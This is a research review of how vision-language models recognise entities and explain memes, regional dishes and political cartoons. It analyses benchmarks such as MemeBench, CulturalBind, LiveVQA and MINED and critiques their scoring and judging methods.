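A model can also fail to recognise something it knows well. Min and colleagues describe a painting of two bearded men in a dim room. A model picks the wrong painting if it notices only two scholars in discussion. If it also notices the keys beside the seated man, it can recall that keys are the traditional attribute of Saint Peter, and that his companion with a book may be Saint Paul. In Panofsky's example, a knife identifies Saint Bartholomew in the same way. In both cases, cultural knowledge helps the model recognise the figure as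 well as interpret the picture.

The researchers measured how much such clues help. They chose pictures that a model had identified correctly in some but not all of eight attempts, which showed that it could recognise the entity. They took one failed attempt, inserted a sentence into the reasoning just before the first wrong guess, and let the model continue. A clue such as the keys raised accuracy by 13.3 points, compared with 2.1 points for a general description of the picture. When they inserted the sentence after the wrong guess, a clue still added 7.2 points, while a description didn't help.

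The clues were very strong hints. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote them after seeing the right answer, and the researchers kept a clue only if GPT-6 Luna could name the entity from it without the picture. The experiment shows that models often had the knowledge to identify an entity but missed the detail they needed to recall it. It doesn't show how often a model could find such a detail by itself.

Training models to look for clues helped only a little. Min and colleagues rewarded two small models for mentioning clues. On entities that did not appear in the training, average recognition accuracy rose from 32.6% to 34.5% for Qwen3.5-4B and from 35.6% to 37.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. The models' scores on factual questions about pictures rose by 2.0 and 1.6 points, although the training included no such questions, so better recognition let them use facts they already had.

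Most of the recognition failures remained, and many pictures contained no clues. The researchers' method found clues for only 30.4% of the questions in WorldVQA, one of the test sets. The WorldVQA paper attributes failures on the test to the rarity of the entities. A model that has seen few pictures of a minor politician may not know what that politician looks like, and it cannot learn this by examining the image more closely.

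### Dishes and musical instruments

Dishes, instruments and festivals raise a similar problem. *CulturalMenuBench* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could match Chinese dishes to regional cuisines, such as those of Sichuan or Anhui. Leading models scored 94 to 97% on simpler four-option questions, such as matching a dish to its name or ingredients. When the four options were regional cuisines, none of eight models scored above 56.1%.

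The researchers then gave three models only the names of the dishes instead of the photographs, after deleting any words that revealed the cuisine.

| | Photograph only | Dish name only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 51.3% | 68.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.8% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5 | 58.2% | 69.8% |

The models did better without seeing the food. In a related test, adding the dish name to the photograph raised accuracy by 10 to 14 points, while chain-of-thought reasoning raised it by less than 2. Reasoning probably helped so little because a model that can't identify a dish can't write its name in the chain of thought. Qwen3.6-Plus and GPT-5 did slightly worse with both the name and the photograph than with the name alone, so the photographs did not help them.

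Zeng and colleagues conclude that the models contain knowledge of regional cuisines but can't apply it to photographs of the food. This is probably true of many dishes, but a dish's name can also give information that a photograph lacks, such as a seasoning or cooking method, and dishes from two regions may look almost the same. People also found the task hard, with five averaging 61.2% on a sample of the questions and their majority vote reaching 69.0%. Accuracy also depended heavily on how distinctive the food looked. Models averaged 78.4% on Sichuan dishes, which are often red with chilli oil, and 18.8% on Anhui dishes, although the dataset has only seven of these.

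*Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference across a wider range of cultures. Its benchmark, CulturalBind, covers 1,090 dishes, instruments, festivals and other things from 14 world regions. One is the nadaswaram, a wind instrument with a wooden body and a flaring bell. The researchers asked models to describe each thing from its name, answer factual questions about it, recognise it in a picture, and answer the same questions with the picture instead of the name.

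| | Describe from name | Facts from name | Recognise in picture | Facts from picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 56.2% | 32.4% | 34.6% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.4% | 47.1% | 36.3% | 28.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.8% | 52.2% | 43.1% | 33.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 67.7% | 44.6% | 40.2% |

GPT-5.2 could describe nine tenths of these things but recognised fewer than half. Larger models mostly gained knowledge about the names. From the 4B to the 32B version of Qwen3-VL, the description score rose by 21 points and the recognition score by less than 2.

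Nikandrou and colleagues also report that a model's ability to describe something correlates only weakly with its ability to recognise it. For GPT-5.2 the correlation is 0.18. They take this as evidence that the two kinds of knowledge are largely separate, and that the link doesn't strengthen in better models. But GPT-5.2 recognised 41.0% of the things it could describe and only 18.8% of the others, which is a large difference. The correlation is low partly because so few things fall into the second group:

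correlation = (difference between the groups ÷ standard deviation) × √(p(1 − p))

Here *p* is the share of things that the model can describe. It is 90.5%, which makes the square root 0.29. If the model could describe only half of them, the square root would be 0.5 and, with the same difference and standard deviation, the correlation would be about 0.30. Knowing about something and knowing what it looks like are therefore more closely linked than the reported correlation suggests, though the link is still far from perfect.

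### Teaching a model a name

If a model's only problem is that it can't name what a picture shows, teaching it the name should let it recall what it knows about the thing shown. Nikandrou and colleagues tested this with *knowledge editing*, which changes one thing a model knows without retraining the whole model. They used pictures of things that each model had failed to recognise.

Editing taught the models to name what was in the pictures but did little to help them answer factual questions about it. After the researchers retrained the last layer of Gemma 3 12B, it correctly named every picture used in the editing and 62.4% of new pictures of the same things, but it correctly answered only 17.4% of the factual questions about the pictures. No method raised this score above 28.1% for any of the models. Before any editing, Gemma 3 12B had correctly answered 43.1% of the factual questions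 in the whole benchmark when given only the names. It may have known less about the things it couldn't recognise, which would explain some of the difference.

Late recognition could explain these results, because most of the methods changed the second half of the language model, and a name that first appears there comes after the layers that normally supply facts. However, retraining the connection between the image encoder and the language model instead gave scores only 2 to 5 points higher than retraining the last layer did. A model may thus learn to produce the word "nadaswaram" in response to a picture without connecting that picture to what it has read about the instrument.

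### When the missing fact is itself visual

Naming what an image shows helps a model only if it has learned the relevant fact under that name. *Beyond Entity Recognition* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced VC-VQA, a benchmark of 30,000 questions about visual facts, such as what a person wore at a particular event or how a building looked in an earlier period. The picture shows the same person or building on another occasion, so the model has to remember the answer or find it elsewhere.

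The benchmark has two other kinds of question, both of which rely on facts that a text could supply. In one, the model picks out a person in a group from a visual description and recalls a fact about them. In the other, it receives a fact and has to work out which person in the picture it fits. These are the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 21 models:

| What the model must do | Picture only | With names | With the relevant evidence |
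|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a fact about someone shown | 60.2% | 88.4% | 89.9% |
| Find the person whom a fact fits | 54.1% | 93.2% | 93.4% |
| Recall how something looked elsewhere | 57.0% | 57.5% | 86.4% |

Across all the models, supplying names raised scores by about 39 points on questions that used textual facts and by about 1 point on those that used visual facts. The visual questions required models to see the other picture. Some of the 39-point gain may come from models that had declined to name people rather than failed to recognise them. GPT-4o, for example, rose from 10.4% to 70.4% on the textual questions.

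Satire often depends on the viewer knowing what something looks like. Clark's 1990 cartoon of four wartime leaders leaving the German ship repeats the composition of Tenniel's drawing. A model could name all four leaders and give the title and date of Tenniel's drawing but still miss the resemblance, because detecting it requires recalling what the drawing looks like.

### What counts as missing knowledge

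When a model fails to explain a picture, "it lacked the knowledge" can therefore mean several things. Researchers can tell some of them apart by putting the same question to the model with the name and with the picture, and by asking it separately to name the subject. For textual facts, the results point to different problems:

| Question with the name | Naming the subject | Question with the picture | Likely problem |
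|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right or wrong | Wrong | The model doesn't know the fact |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | It doesn't know what the subject looks like, or missed an identifying detail |
| Right | Right | Wrong | It can't get from the picture to the fact |

Only the first row describes missing knowledge in the usual sense, which more text about the subject might fix. In the second row, the model may lack knowledge of the subject's appearance, which more captioned pictures could help with, or it may have missed a detail, in which case it needs to process the image more carefully. In the third row, the model has both the name and the fact, and might succeed if it wrote the name before answering.

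A single attempt can misclassify a case. Min and colleagues' models sometimes recognised the same subject in several of eight attempts and failed in the others, so a model can have knowledge that it retrieves only sometimes. Repeating each test would show how reliably the model retrieves it.

A model that recognises Bismarck in a photograph may not recognise him in Tenniel's drawing. A test of satire therefore has to check whether a model recognises the people in the cartoon itself. MemeBench does something similar for memes by scoring the identification of people and characters separately.

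## Memes and the references a community shares

An internet meme is a picture, usually with some text, that people copy, alter and pass on. It often depends on earlier memes, or on a film, game or cartoon that its audience knows well. One example has the text "Avengers: Thanos just wiped out half of all life. Plants:" above a puppet monkey looking awkwardly sideways. Viewers need to know that Thanos, a villain in Marvel's films, kills half of all living things, and that the films show people and animals vanishing but mostly ignore plants. It also helps to know that people online use this puppet to represent someone who hopes to avoid attention. The joke is that the plants survived through an oversight and are keeping quiet about it.

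Many tests of recognition and recall use famous people and buildings. Memes refer to far more obscure things, and explaining one also takes inference.

### How MemeBench scores an explanation

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,253 memes for *MemeBench* between June and December 2025. The 768 Chinese memes come from Bilibili, a video platform popular with anime fans, and the 485 English ones come from Reddit and ImgFlip. Half of all the memes concern anime, comics or games, and the rest cover films and television, daily life, public life and mixtures of these. The memes refer to 2,072 different characters, people, works and other entities, and 87% of these appear in only one meme, so a model can't do well just by knowing a few popular characters.

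A bilingual annotator wrote an explanation of every meme. Gemini 3.1 Pro then turned each explanation into a checklist of about 12 items, divided into four components:

- *Visual* covers what the picture shows, including any text, without naming anyone.
- *Identity* covers the exact names of the characters, people and works. "A detective boy" doesn't count as naming the manga character Conan.
- *Knowledge* covers the background facts and conventions that the meme relies on.
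- *Reasoning* covers what triggers the joke, how it works and what it means.

These correspond roughly to seeing, entity recognition, recall and inference, but they describe what a model writes and not how it reached its answer. A component scores 1 if the answer covers every item on its list and 0 otherwise. The overall score for a meme is the product of the four:

Success = Visual × Identity × Knowledge × Reasoning

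An answer therefore fails if it misses even one item. If a model covered each of 12 items 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would succeed on 54% of memes. Two LLM judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1, grade every answer, and a component passes only if both agree.

The standard prompt asks the model to do the same four things in order: describe the picture, name the entities, say what an outsider would need to know, and explain the joke. This makes the model less likely to leave out a fact because it seems too obvious to mention. The prompt may also help the model by telling it to identify the characters first, which a simple question about why the meme is funny would not do.

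### Zhuge Liang and the Oscar

One Chinese meme has the caption "Zhuge Liang after returning from Zhou Yu's funeral". Below it, somebody has edited a bearded face and a traditional black hat onto a man in a modern suit, who smirks and holds up an Oscar statuette.

Zhuge Liang and Zhou Yu are rival strategists in the classical Chinese novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*. Zhuge Liang's schemes help drive Zhou Yu to his death, yet he weeps so movingly at the funeral that Zhou Yu's officers believe him. Many people now joke that the tears were a performance. A full answer covers roughly the following:

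| Component | What the answer has to include |
|---|---|
| Visual | The caption, the hat and beard, the modern suit and the statuette |
| Identity | Zhuge Liang, from the novel, and the Oscar |
| Knowledge | He wept at his rival's funeral, and people joke that he was acting |
| Reasoning | His grief was so convincing, and so fake, that he deserves an award for best actor |

In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model's answer describes an ancient Chinese official with an Oscar but explains the picture as being about political scheming. The answer passes the Visual criterion and fails the other three. The caption names both men, so the model had to recall the right episode from their names but didn't have to recognise a face.

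The components overlap more in some other memes. One shows several glowing feet under the caption "When you are on a bus but have nothing to grab onto". The Identity item is the name of a technique from the manga *Naruto* that ninjas use to stick their feet to surfaces with an energy called chakra. A model that can name the technique can very likely explain what it does, so Identity and Knowledge test almost the same thing here. In a meme about computer memory, the "entities" include the phrase "4 KB of RAM in 1969", which a model can copy from the picture.

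### Results for 26 models

Wang and colleagues gave 26 models a closed-book test. These are some of the results, published in July 2026:

| | Success | Visual | Identity | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.0% | 97.0% | 94.0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.3% | 92.3% | 74.6% | 69.7% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.7% | 86.0% | 68.7% | 65.5% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.9% | 72.5% | 58.7% | 55.1% | 60.7% |
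| Claude Opus 5 | 38.3% | 74.7% | 50.4% | 50.9% | 57.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 71.1% | 59.2% | 54.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 14.5% | 53.2% | 30.6% | 26.1% | 27.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1.0% | 21.1% | 8.3% | 5.2% | 4.9% |

The human scores come from two bilingual people familiar with meme culture, who explained a sample of 150 memes. Gemini 3.1 Pro was within 5 points of them on Visual but about 20 points behind on Identity and Knowledge. Every model scored higher on Visual than on Knowledge, by 22.6 points in Gemini's case.

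Like the imaginary Models A and B, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K2.5 have nearly equal success rates but different weaknesses. Opus described the pictures correctly slightly more often, while Kimi's rate of naming the entities correctly was 8.8 points higher.

The ranking also depends on how much the benchmark tests knowledge of anime, comics and games. Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol in each of the other four subject areas, but Sol came out ahead overall because it succeeded 32.2% of the time on memes about these subjects, compared with 23.4% for Opus. On the 68 memes about public life, which are probably the closest to political satire, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.0% and Opus 70.6%.

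Wang and colleagues emphasise Knowledge as the bottleneck, but whether it is weaker than Identity depends on the judge. All 26 models scored lower on Knowledge than on Identity when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge, and lower on Identity when GPT-5.1 was. Gemini 3.1 Pro's own gap between Visual and Knowledge also fell to 9.9 points with GPT-5.1 as the only judge. The results show that models handle references less well than visible details, but not whether they have more trouble naming things or recalling facts about them. The answer may differ between models. Dipto, Ahamed and Kabir (2026) tested models on South Asian memes in *MemeCULT-1K* and report that closed models fail mainly because they misidentify entities and references, and open models mainly because of wider gaps in cultural knowledge.

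### Chinese and English memes

Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 76.7% of the English memes but only 49.9% of the Chinese ones. Its Visual score was just 4.9 points lower on the Chinese memes, but its Identity score was 20.2 points lower and its Knowledge score 22.2 points lower. It could evidently read and describe the Chinese memes but missed more of their references. Models from Chinese companies also did worse on the Chinese memes. Kimi K2.5 scored 32.4% on them and 46.6% on the English ones.

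One possible explanation is that anime, comics and games account for 59% of the Chinese memes but only 36% of the English ones. Wang and colleagues publish separate scores for this group, from which the scores for all the other memes follow by subtraction:

| | Anime, comics and games: Chinese | Anime, comics and games: English | Other memes: Chinese | Other memes: English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
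| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 65% | 54% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% | 37% | 37% | 63% |

The mix of subjects explains little of the gap between the languages. If the Chinese set had the same proportion of memes about anime, comics and games as the English one, Gemini's score on it would rise by less than 2 points. For both models, the gap is largest on memes about other subjects. Anime fans in both languages may refer to many of the same Japanese works, while jokes about television, celebrities and daily life are more local.

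The Chinese memes may also be harder for everyone. Human scores for each language would help settle this, but Wang and colleagues report only a combined score.

### How often inference fails

Because each component either passes or fails, an answer can have 16 different patterns. The table groups them for three models:

| Pattern | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
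| All four pass | 60.3% | 40.9% | 1.0% |
| Only Visual fails | 1.4% | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| Only Identity fails | 3.9% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Only Knowledge fails | 6.5% | 5.3% | 0.6% |
| Only Reasoning fails | 1.4% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Only Visual passes | 12.1% | 12.9% | 14.8% |
| All four fail | 3.4% | 15.7% | 72.1% |
| Other combinations | 11.1% | 15.8% | 10.1% |

Gemini most often failed by describing the picture correctly but getting everything else wrong. These answers don't show which step failed first, because a model that doesn't recognise a character will often also miss the background and the joke.

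Wang and colleagues also calculate that the median model named the entities but not the background in 13.0% of its answers, and gave the background without the names in 5.2%, though their full table of patterns gives medians of about 10% and 7%. The median model passed both Identity and Knowledge but failed Reasoning in only 2.2%, which matches the table. This low rate seems to suggest that once a model has the names and the facts, it almost always gets the joke.

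However, the 2.2% is a share of all answers, including the many that lacked the names or the facts. The better question is how often Reasoning failed among answers that had both:

| | Answers with both names and background | Share of these that missed the joke |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.8% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.8% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.5% | 6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 18.7% | 14% |
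| InternVL3.5-8B | 2.3% | 48% |

InternVL3.5-8B missed the joke in about half of these answers, though there were only about 29 of them. Its figure in the original calculation was low mostly because it rarely supplied the names and the background. The strongest models rarely failed by either calculation.

That still doesn't show that inference is easy for the strongest models, because a model may supply the right background only after it has worked out the joke. A model that recognises Zhuge Liang may know dozens of stories about him, including one in which he saves an undefended city by sitting calmly on its wall until the enemy suspects a trap and retreats. To pass Knowledge, the model has to choose the funeral and realise that the tears matter because of the Oscar, which is already a large part of the inference. If it tells the story of the undefended city instead, the judges will fail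 it on Knowledge, even if it knows all about the funeral.

In the multiplication formula, each component's number depends on the assumed order of the steps. Both columns below use the same answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the four numbers in each column multiply to its success rate of 60.3%. As before, each number is calculated only from the answers that passed every earlier component. The first column assumes the usual order, with Reasoning last. The second puts Reasoning directly after Visual, as if the model got the joke before filling in the names and facts.

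| | Reasoning last | Reasoning second |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 92% | 92% |
| Identity | 77% | 90% |
| Knowledge | 86% | 90% |
| Reasoning | 98% | 80% |

Reasoning is the strongest component in the first column and the weakest in the second. Neither order is likely to be right for every meme. It's impossible to tell from the written answers which is closer, because the prompt requires the joke to come last, whatever order the model worked in.

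Gemini also often got the joke without passing Knowledge. Of the answers that failed Knowledge, 35% still passed Reasoning, as did 61% of those that failed Knowledge but named the entities. Many of these answers probably left out a fact that was on the checklist but not essential to the joke. For example, the checklist for the meme about computer memory includes the fact that 8 GB is now a basic amount for a personal computer. Failing Knowledge is therefore not always the reason a model misses a joke.

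Giving the model the facts about the funeral would be a cleaner test, but it would also spare the model some of the inference, as the notes on the comics did in YesBut V2.

### One model in three roles

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came first on the benchmark, also wrote the checklists and marked the answers. Wang and colleagues ran several checks on the benchmark that address some of the worries about this, but not all.

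The researchers first tested whether other people shared the annotator's interpretations. Two people explained 150 of the memes without seeing the original explanations, and a third compared the results. The interpretations fully agreed for 124 memes, partly agreed for 23, and conflicted for 3, and the researchers revised the reference explanations for those 3. This is good evidence that people agree on the meaning of most memes in the set. If the other 1,103 memes have the same rate of conflict, about 22 of them would need a similar revision.

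They next compared the judges with people on 150 answers from various models, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The two judges together reached 0.81 with the human verdicts on Success, close to the 0.84 between two people. Because the sample was balanced across model families, only a few of the answers can have come from Gemini 3.1 Pro, so this check could miss a slight tendency by that judge to score its own answers too highly.

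The two judges' separate scores are more useful for detecting favouritism. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its own answers a success rate of 62.8%, while GPT-5.1 gave them 72.7%. Gemini also scored the other leading models lower than GPT-5.1 did, by 12.6 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.2 for Claude Opus 5, so there is no clear sign that it favoured itself. Gemini ranked first with both judges.

Gemini could still have an advantage, because both judges used checklists that it had written. A human explanation of a meme may mention many details, and the checklist depends on how Gemini divided them into separate requirements. If Gemini tends to mention the same kinds of facts in its own explanations as it listed in the requirements, its answers will match the checklists more closely than equally good answers from another model. Wang and colleagues report that the two judges ranked the models almost identically,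 but this can't reveal a bias that affects both. They could test for it by having another model, or people, write checklists from the same human explanations and then marking the answers again.

*MemeMind* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study about search tools, avoids part of the problem because it tests no GPT models, though GPT-5 drafted the benchmark's explanations and served as one of two judges.

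### The same model on BasedBench

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.2% on BasedBench, another meme benchmark from July 2026. BasedBench has 519 memes from Reddit and takes its explanations from comments below the original posts. At least three comments had to agree on an explanation, and a person then checked the meme. The models received only the image.

| | Memes explained correctly |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% |
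| GPT-5.5 | 80.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 48.9% |

Differences in language and scoring can account for the 25-point gap between Gemini's two results. On the English memes in MemeBench, its success rate was already 76.7%. In BasedBench, a model is also scored only on whether it got the joke, including the references the joke depends on, and doesn't have to describe the picture fully. The closest measure in MemeBench is Reasoning, on which Gemini scored 91.1% for the English memes, slightly higher than its BasedBench result.

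BasedBench accepts the majority verdict of three LLM judges, while MemeBench requires its judges to be unanimous. In one BasedBench case, two judges accepted an explanation of a joke about Benjamin Franklin's love life, and the third rejected it for missing some specifics. The answer counted as correct, but a similar split on MemeBench would count as a failure. Wang and colleagues also calculated scores under a more lenient rule that accepts any three of the four components. This raised Gemini's score from 60.3% to 73.5% but hardly changed the ranking.

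BasedBench includes only memes that several commenters could explain in the same way, which probably excludes some of the most obscure ones. Its explanations come from public comments, so a model's training data may include some of them.

A model can guess a meme's general topic and still explain the joke incorrectly. In one meme, a husband comes home and finds that the third light on his Wii controller is on. The light means that he is player three, so two other controllers must already be in use, and he concludes that his wife is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.7 guessed that the joke was about an unfaithful wife but invented a different explanation for it, and all three judges rejected its answer.

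Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on BasedBench, where people checked the explanations and the judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and GLM-5.2. This helps to show that Gemini's lead on MemeBench was not just a product of its own checklists.

### Newer models and social roles

*IRON-Meme* (2026), a benchmark from October, tests whether models, including some newer ones, can identify a meme's viewpoint, the social identities in it and the narrative role of each. Gemini 3.6 had the highest F1 scores for viewpoints (93.2%) and roles (64.1%), and Kimi K3 had the highest for identities (52.8%).

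On identities, the two leading models found about three quarters of the correct labels, but fewer than half of the labels they gave were right. Most of the other models also added too many identities and roles. GPT-4o similarly read too much into Chinese pictures. In both cases, the models seem to have learned many possible meanings for a picture but to be less good at identifying which ones apply.

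These scores can't show how far models have improved since MemeBench, because the tasks are so different. A model may be able to label somebody's role in a meme's story without recognising the source or explaining the joke.

### Misreadings between Americans and Chinese

People from another community can also misread a meme, and members of the original community may not foresee how. For *MemeBridge*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to submit ten memes each, explain them, and predict how someone from another culture might misunderstand them. The instructions gave the example of "Netflix and chill", which a foreigner might take as an invitation to watch a film rather than to have sex. The researchers removed poor explanations and memes that other Americans didn't consider culturally significant, which left 621 memes.

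They then showed these memes to 63 Chinese participants and had two people answer a question about each one. The participants chose between the right explanation, a misreading based on the American's prediction, and a misreading GPT-4 wrote after being told to imagine a Chinese viewer who knew little about the United States.

| Option | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| The right explanation | 58.8% |
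| The misreading that Americans predicted | 17.1% |
| The misreading that GPT-4 wrote | 24.0% |

Random guessing would have been right a third of the time, so the participants understood many of the memes, or could at least recognise a plausible explanation. Zhu and colleagues infer from the wrong answers that Americans have trouble predicting how Chinese people will misread their memes. The test supports this only weakly, because GPT-4's option may have been more tempting simply because it was better written or closer to the right answer. Open-ended questions would show more clearly what Chinese viewers misunderstand.

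They also conclude that the errors came more from missing cultural knowledge than from missing general knowledge. GPT-4o had sorted the memes into 529 that needed knowledge specific to the United States and 92 that didn't. Chinese participants were indeed worse at judging whether the cultural memes were positive, negative or neutral (43.5% correct, compared with 53.0% for the general ones). But they chose the right explanation slightly more often for the cultural memes (59.7%) than for the general ones (54.0%), a difference that could be due to chance. If missing cultural knowledge were the main obstacle to understanding the memes, they should have chosen the right explanation less often for the cultural ones.

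The study also lacks an American comparison group for the multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear how many of the Chinese participants' errors were due to culture and how many to hard or ambiguous questions. The researchers recruited through university mailing lists and social media groups for Chinese international communities, so some participants may have known more about American culture than most people in China do.

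Four older models answered the same questions. GPT-4o chose the right explanation 75.4% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL-3B 68.8%, both better than the Chinese participants. Llama 3.2 Vision scored 55.2% and GLM-4V 52.8%. Some models may have done better because training largely on English text probably exposed them to far more about American celebrities and meme formats than many of the participants had seen. Like the participants, the models chose GPT-4's misreading more often than the one Americans had predicted.

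Zhu and colleagues also told the models to answer as an American or as a Chinese person. When GPT-4o answered as an American, its explanations were closer to those of the people who had submitted the memes. But its multiple-choice score fell from 75.4% to 72.7% as an American and to 72.3% as a Chinese person. The instruction seems to have changed how the model wrote about the memes more than how well it understood them.

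## Political satire and current events

Many memes refer to films or manga that stay the same for years, while a newspaper cartoon more often refers to something that happened that week. The cartoonist can leave the event unexplained because readers have just heard about it, so a viewer who hasn't may be unable to work out the point.

### What a topical cartoon demands

Suppose that a government announces the closure of rural railway lines. The next day, a cartoonist draws the finance minister as a surgeon sawing off a patient's healthy leg, without any names or labels. To understand the cartoon, a viewer has to do four things:

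- *Recognise the caricature.* The surgeon is the finance minister.
- *Know the event.* The minister has just announced the closures.
- *Know the dispute.* The government says the lines lose money, while its opponents say that villages depend on them.
- *Infer the artist's stance.* The leg is healthy, so the artist thinks the minister is destroying something that worked.

The cartoon would defend the closures if the leg were black with gangrene, even though the person, event and dispute would be the same. Most political cartoons are critical, so a model can often be right just by guessing that the artist disapproves. A test of stance therefore needs some cartoons that side with the person they show.

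Some cartoons require knowledge of two events. Cartoon Movement's *The least innovating profession in the world (and that's a good thing)* mentions the idea of a cartoon about Vladimir Putin based on the 2022 Oscars, where the actor Will Smith slapped the comedian Chris Rock. But it argues that most of the visual language of cartoons lasts much longer than such references. One of its examples is James Gillray's 1805 print of William Pitt and Napoleon carving up the globe. A model may therefore interpret a cartoon's symbols well but lack any information about its subject.

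A model that does not identify the person or event that a political cartoon refers to can give only a general interpretation. In a demonstration from *LLaVA-Interactive* (2023), a model described an editorial cartoon as showing a man in a suit pulled by a giant rubber band. It did not name the man or any event, and suggested that the cartoon might be about his weight or about expectations of professional appearance.

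There is little direct evidence about newer models. Liang and colleagues count editorial cartoons as a form of multimodal humour, but no published benchmark appears to test whether models can explain political cartoons specifically. One of the closest datasets is *ArPoMeme* (Zaghouani, Attia and colleagues, 2026), which contains about 7,300 Arabic political memes. Its labels record the political leaning of the Facebook page that posted each meme, and whether the meme expresses hostility, sets one group against another or calls for action. A model could predict all of these without understanding the joke. Most of the useful evidence comes from tests that use photographs or text to examine one demand of understanding cartoons at a time.

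### Recognising a caricature

A caricature exaggerates whatever makes a face unusual. *A Survey on Heterogeneous Face Recognition* (2014) describes this with an imaginary space in which every face is a point. A line from the average face to a particular person's face, continued beyond it, leads to that person's caricature:

caricature = average face + *k* × (person's face − average face), where *k* is greater than 1

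If the average nose is 5 cm long and a politician's is 6 cm, a caricature that triples the difference (*k* = 3) has a nose of 8 cm. The exaggeration keeps the features that distinguish the politician from other people, which may be why people sometimes recognise a familiar person more easily from a caricature than from an accurate picture.

Older face-recognition programs had much more trouble. *WebCaricature* (2017), a dataset of 12,016 images of 252 people, tests whether a program can tell that a caricature and a photograph show the same person. It reports that computers performed poorly on caricatures at the time. For *Deep Cross Modal Learning for Caricature Verification and Identification(CaVINet)* (2018), researchers tried a tool that only had to find the faces, but it found one in just 89.2% of the caricatures, so they cropped the faces by hand.

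These results are a poor guide to current VLMs, which learn from captioned images of all kinds, including cartoons. A model has probably seen many caricatures of a long-serving president but few or none of a newly appointed minister. Readers may not recognize the minister either, so cartoonists often write a name on a briefcase or a door. Such labels also help a model, so a test of caricature recognition should score labelled and unlabelled drawings separately.

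### Events near the knowledge cutoff

If the railway closures came after a model's knowledge cutoff, a model without search has to rely on clues in the drawing, such as a ticket in the patient's pocket. Developers usually release a model months after its cutoff, and people may use it for years, so the number of events missing from its training data keeps growing.

A model's training data may also contain little about events shortly before its cutoff. Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025) point out in *Comparing Apples to Oranges* that reporting and discussion about a topic grow over time. If the minister announced the closures a week before the cutoff, the data might include the first news reports but not the later arguments. The model could then recognize a reference to the closures but not to the dispute, and its training data would include few explanations of cartoons about either.

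### LiveVQA

*Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge* (Fu, Peng et al., 2025) introduces LiveVQA, which tests knowledge of recent images. It draws on news articles, YouTube videos and academic papers from April 2024 to May 2025. For each image, the model must first identify something, such as the person, place or event, and then answer a second question about a related fact that the image doesn't show. The test set has 1,500 images and 3,000 questions.

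These are the results for news images:

| | Identify what is shown | Recall a related fact |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no search | 27.0% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no search | 28.0% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4.1, text search | 25.0% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4.1, image and text search | 42.0% | 27.2% |

A model can answer some of the first questions without knowing the news, for example by recognising an old building in a new photograph. The second questions depend more on the event itself, and without search no model correctly answered more than 5.8% of the ones about news images.

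The scores would be higher on a random selection of news images. Fu and colleagues tried the questions on four strong models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and removed any question that half of the models answered correctly.

The knowledge cutoff alone doesn't explain the results. Gemini's cutoff was January 2025, seven months after GPT-4.1's, so it could have learned about many more of the events, yet the two models scored almost the same. Thin coverage of recent events may be one reason, and removing the easier questions may also have hidden Gemini's advantage. Comparing each model's accuracy on images from before and after its own cutoff would measure the cutoff's effect more directly.

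Newer models do much better with search tools. In *Selection-Based Structured Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report 66.0% for GPT-5.2 and 59.7% for Gemini 3 Pro on an earlier version of LiveVQA. The tools may not account for all of the improvement, because the events in any fixed test become less recent over time, and newer models may have learned about these events in training.

### Outdated answers and undated pictures

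A model that has missed a change may give an answer that used to be right. *MINED* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 4,208 questions about facts that change over time, such as who leads a country or which club a footballer plays for. The model sees a picture of the subject, and the question may ask about the present or about a particular date:

| | "Currently" | On a given date |
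|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.3% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.6% | 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.3% | 41.7% |

Gemini had evidently learned most of the facts but often failed to identify the current one. Some of these errors were unavoidable, since the latest change may have come after the model's cutoff. Jiang and colleagues classify 53.5% of GPT-4.1's answers about the present as outdated, 18.4% as irrelevant and 28.0% as up to date. This breakdown is only a rough guide, because it doesn't quite fit the scores. They count an answer as up to date if any of four versions of the question produces the latest fact, so the up-to-date share should be at least as high as the average score, which is 37.6%.

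An outdated fact can be more misleading than a missing one. A model with outdated information about who is finance minister may connect the railway cartoon with the previous minister's policies and give a fluent but wrong explanation. Political questions were among the easier ones, as models did better on countries' leaders than on athletes and sports champions.

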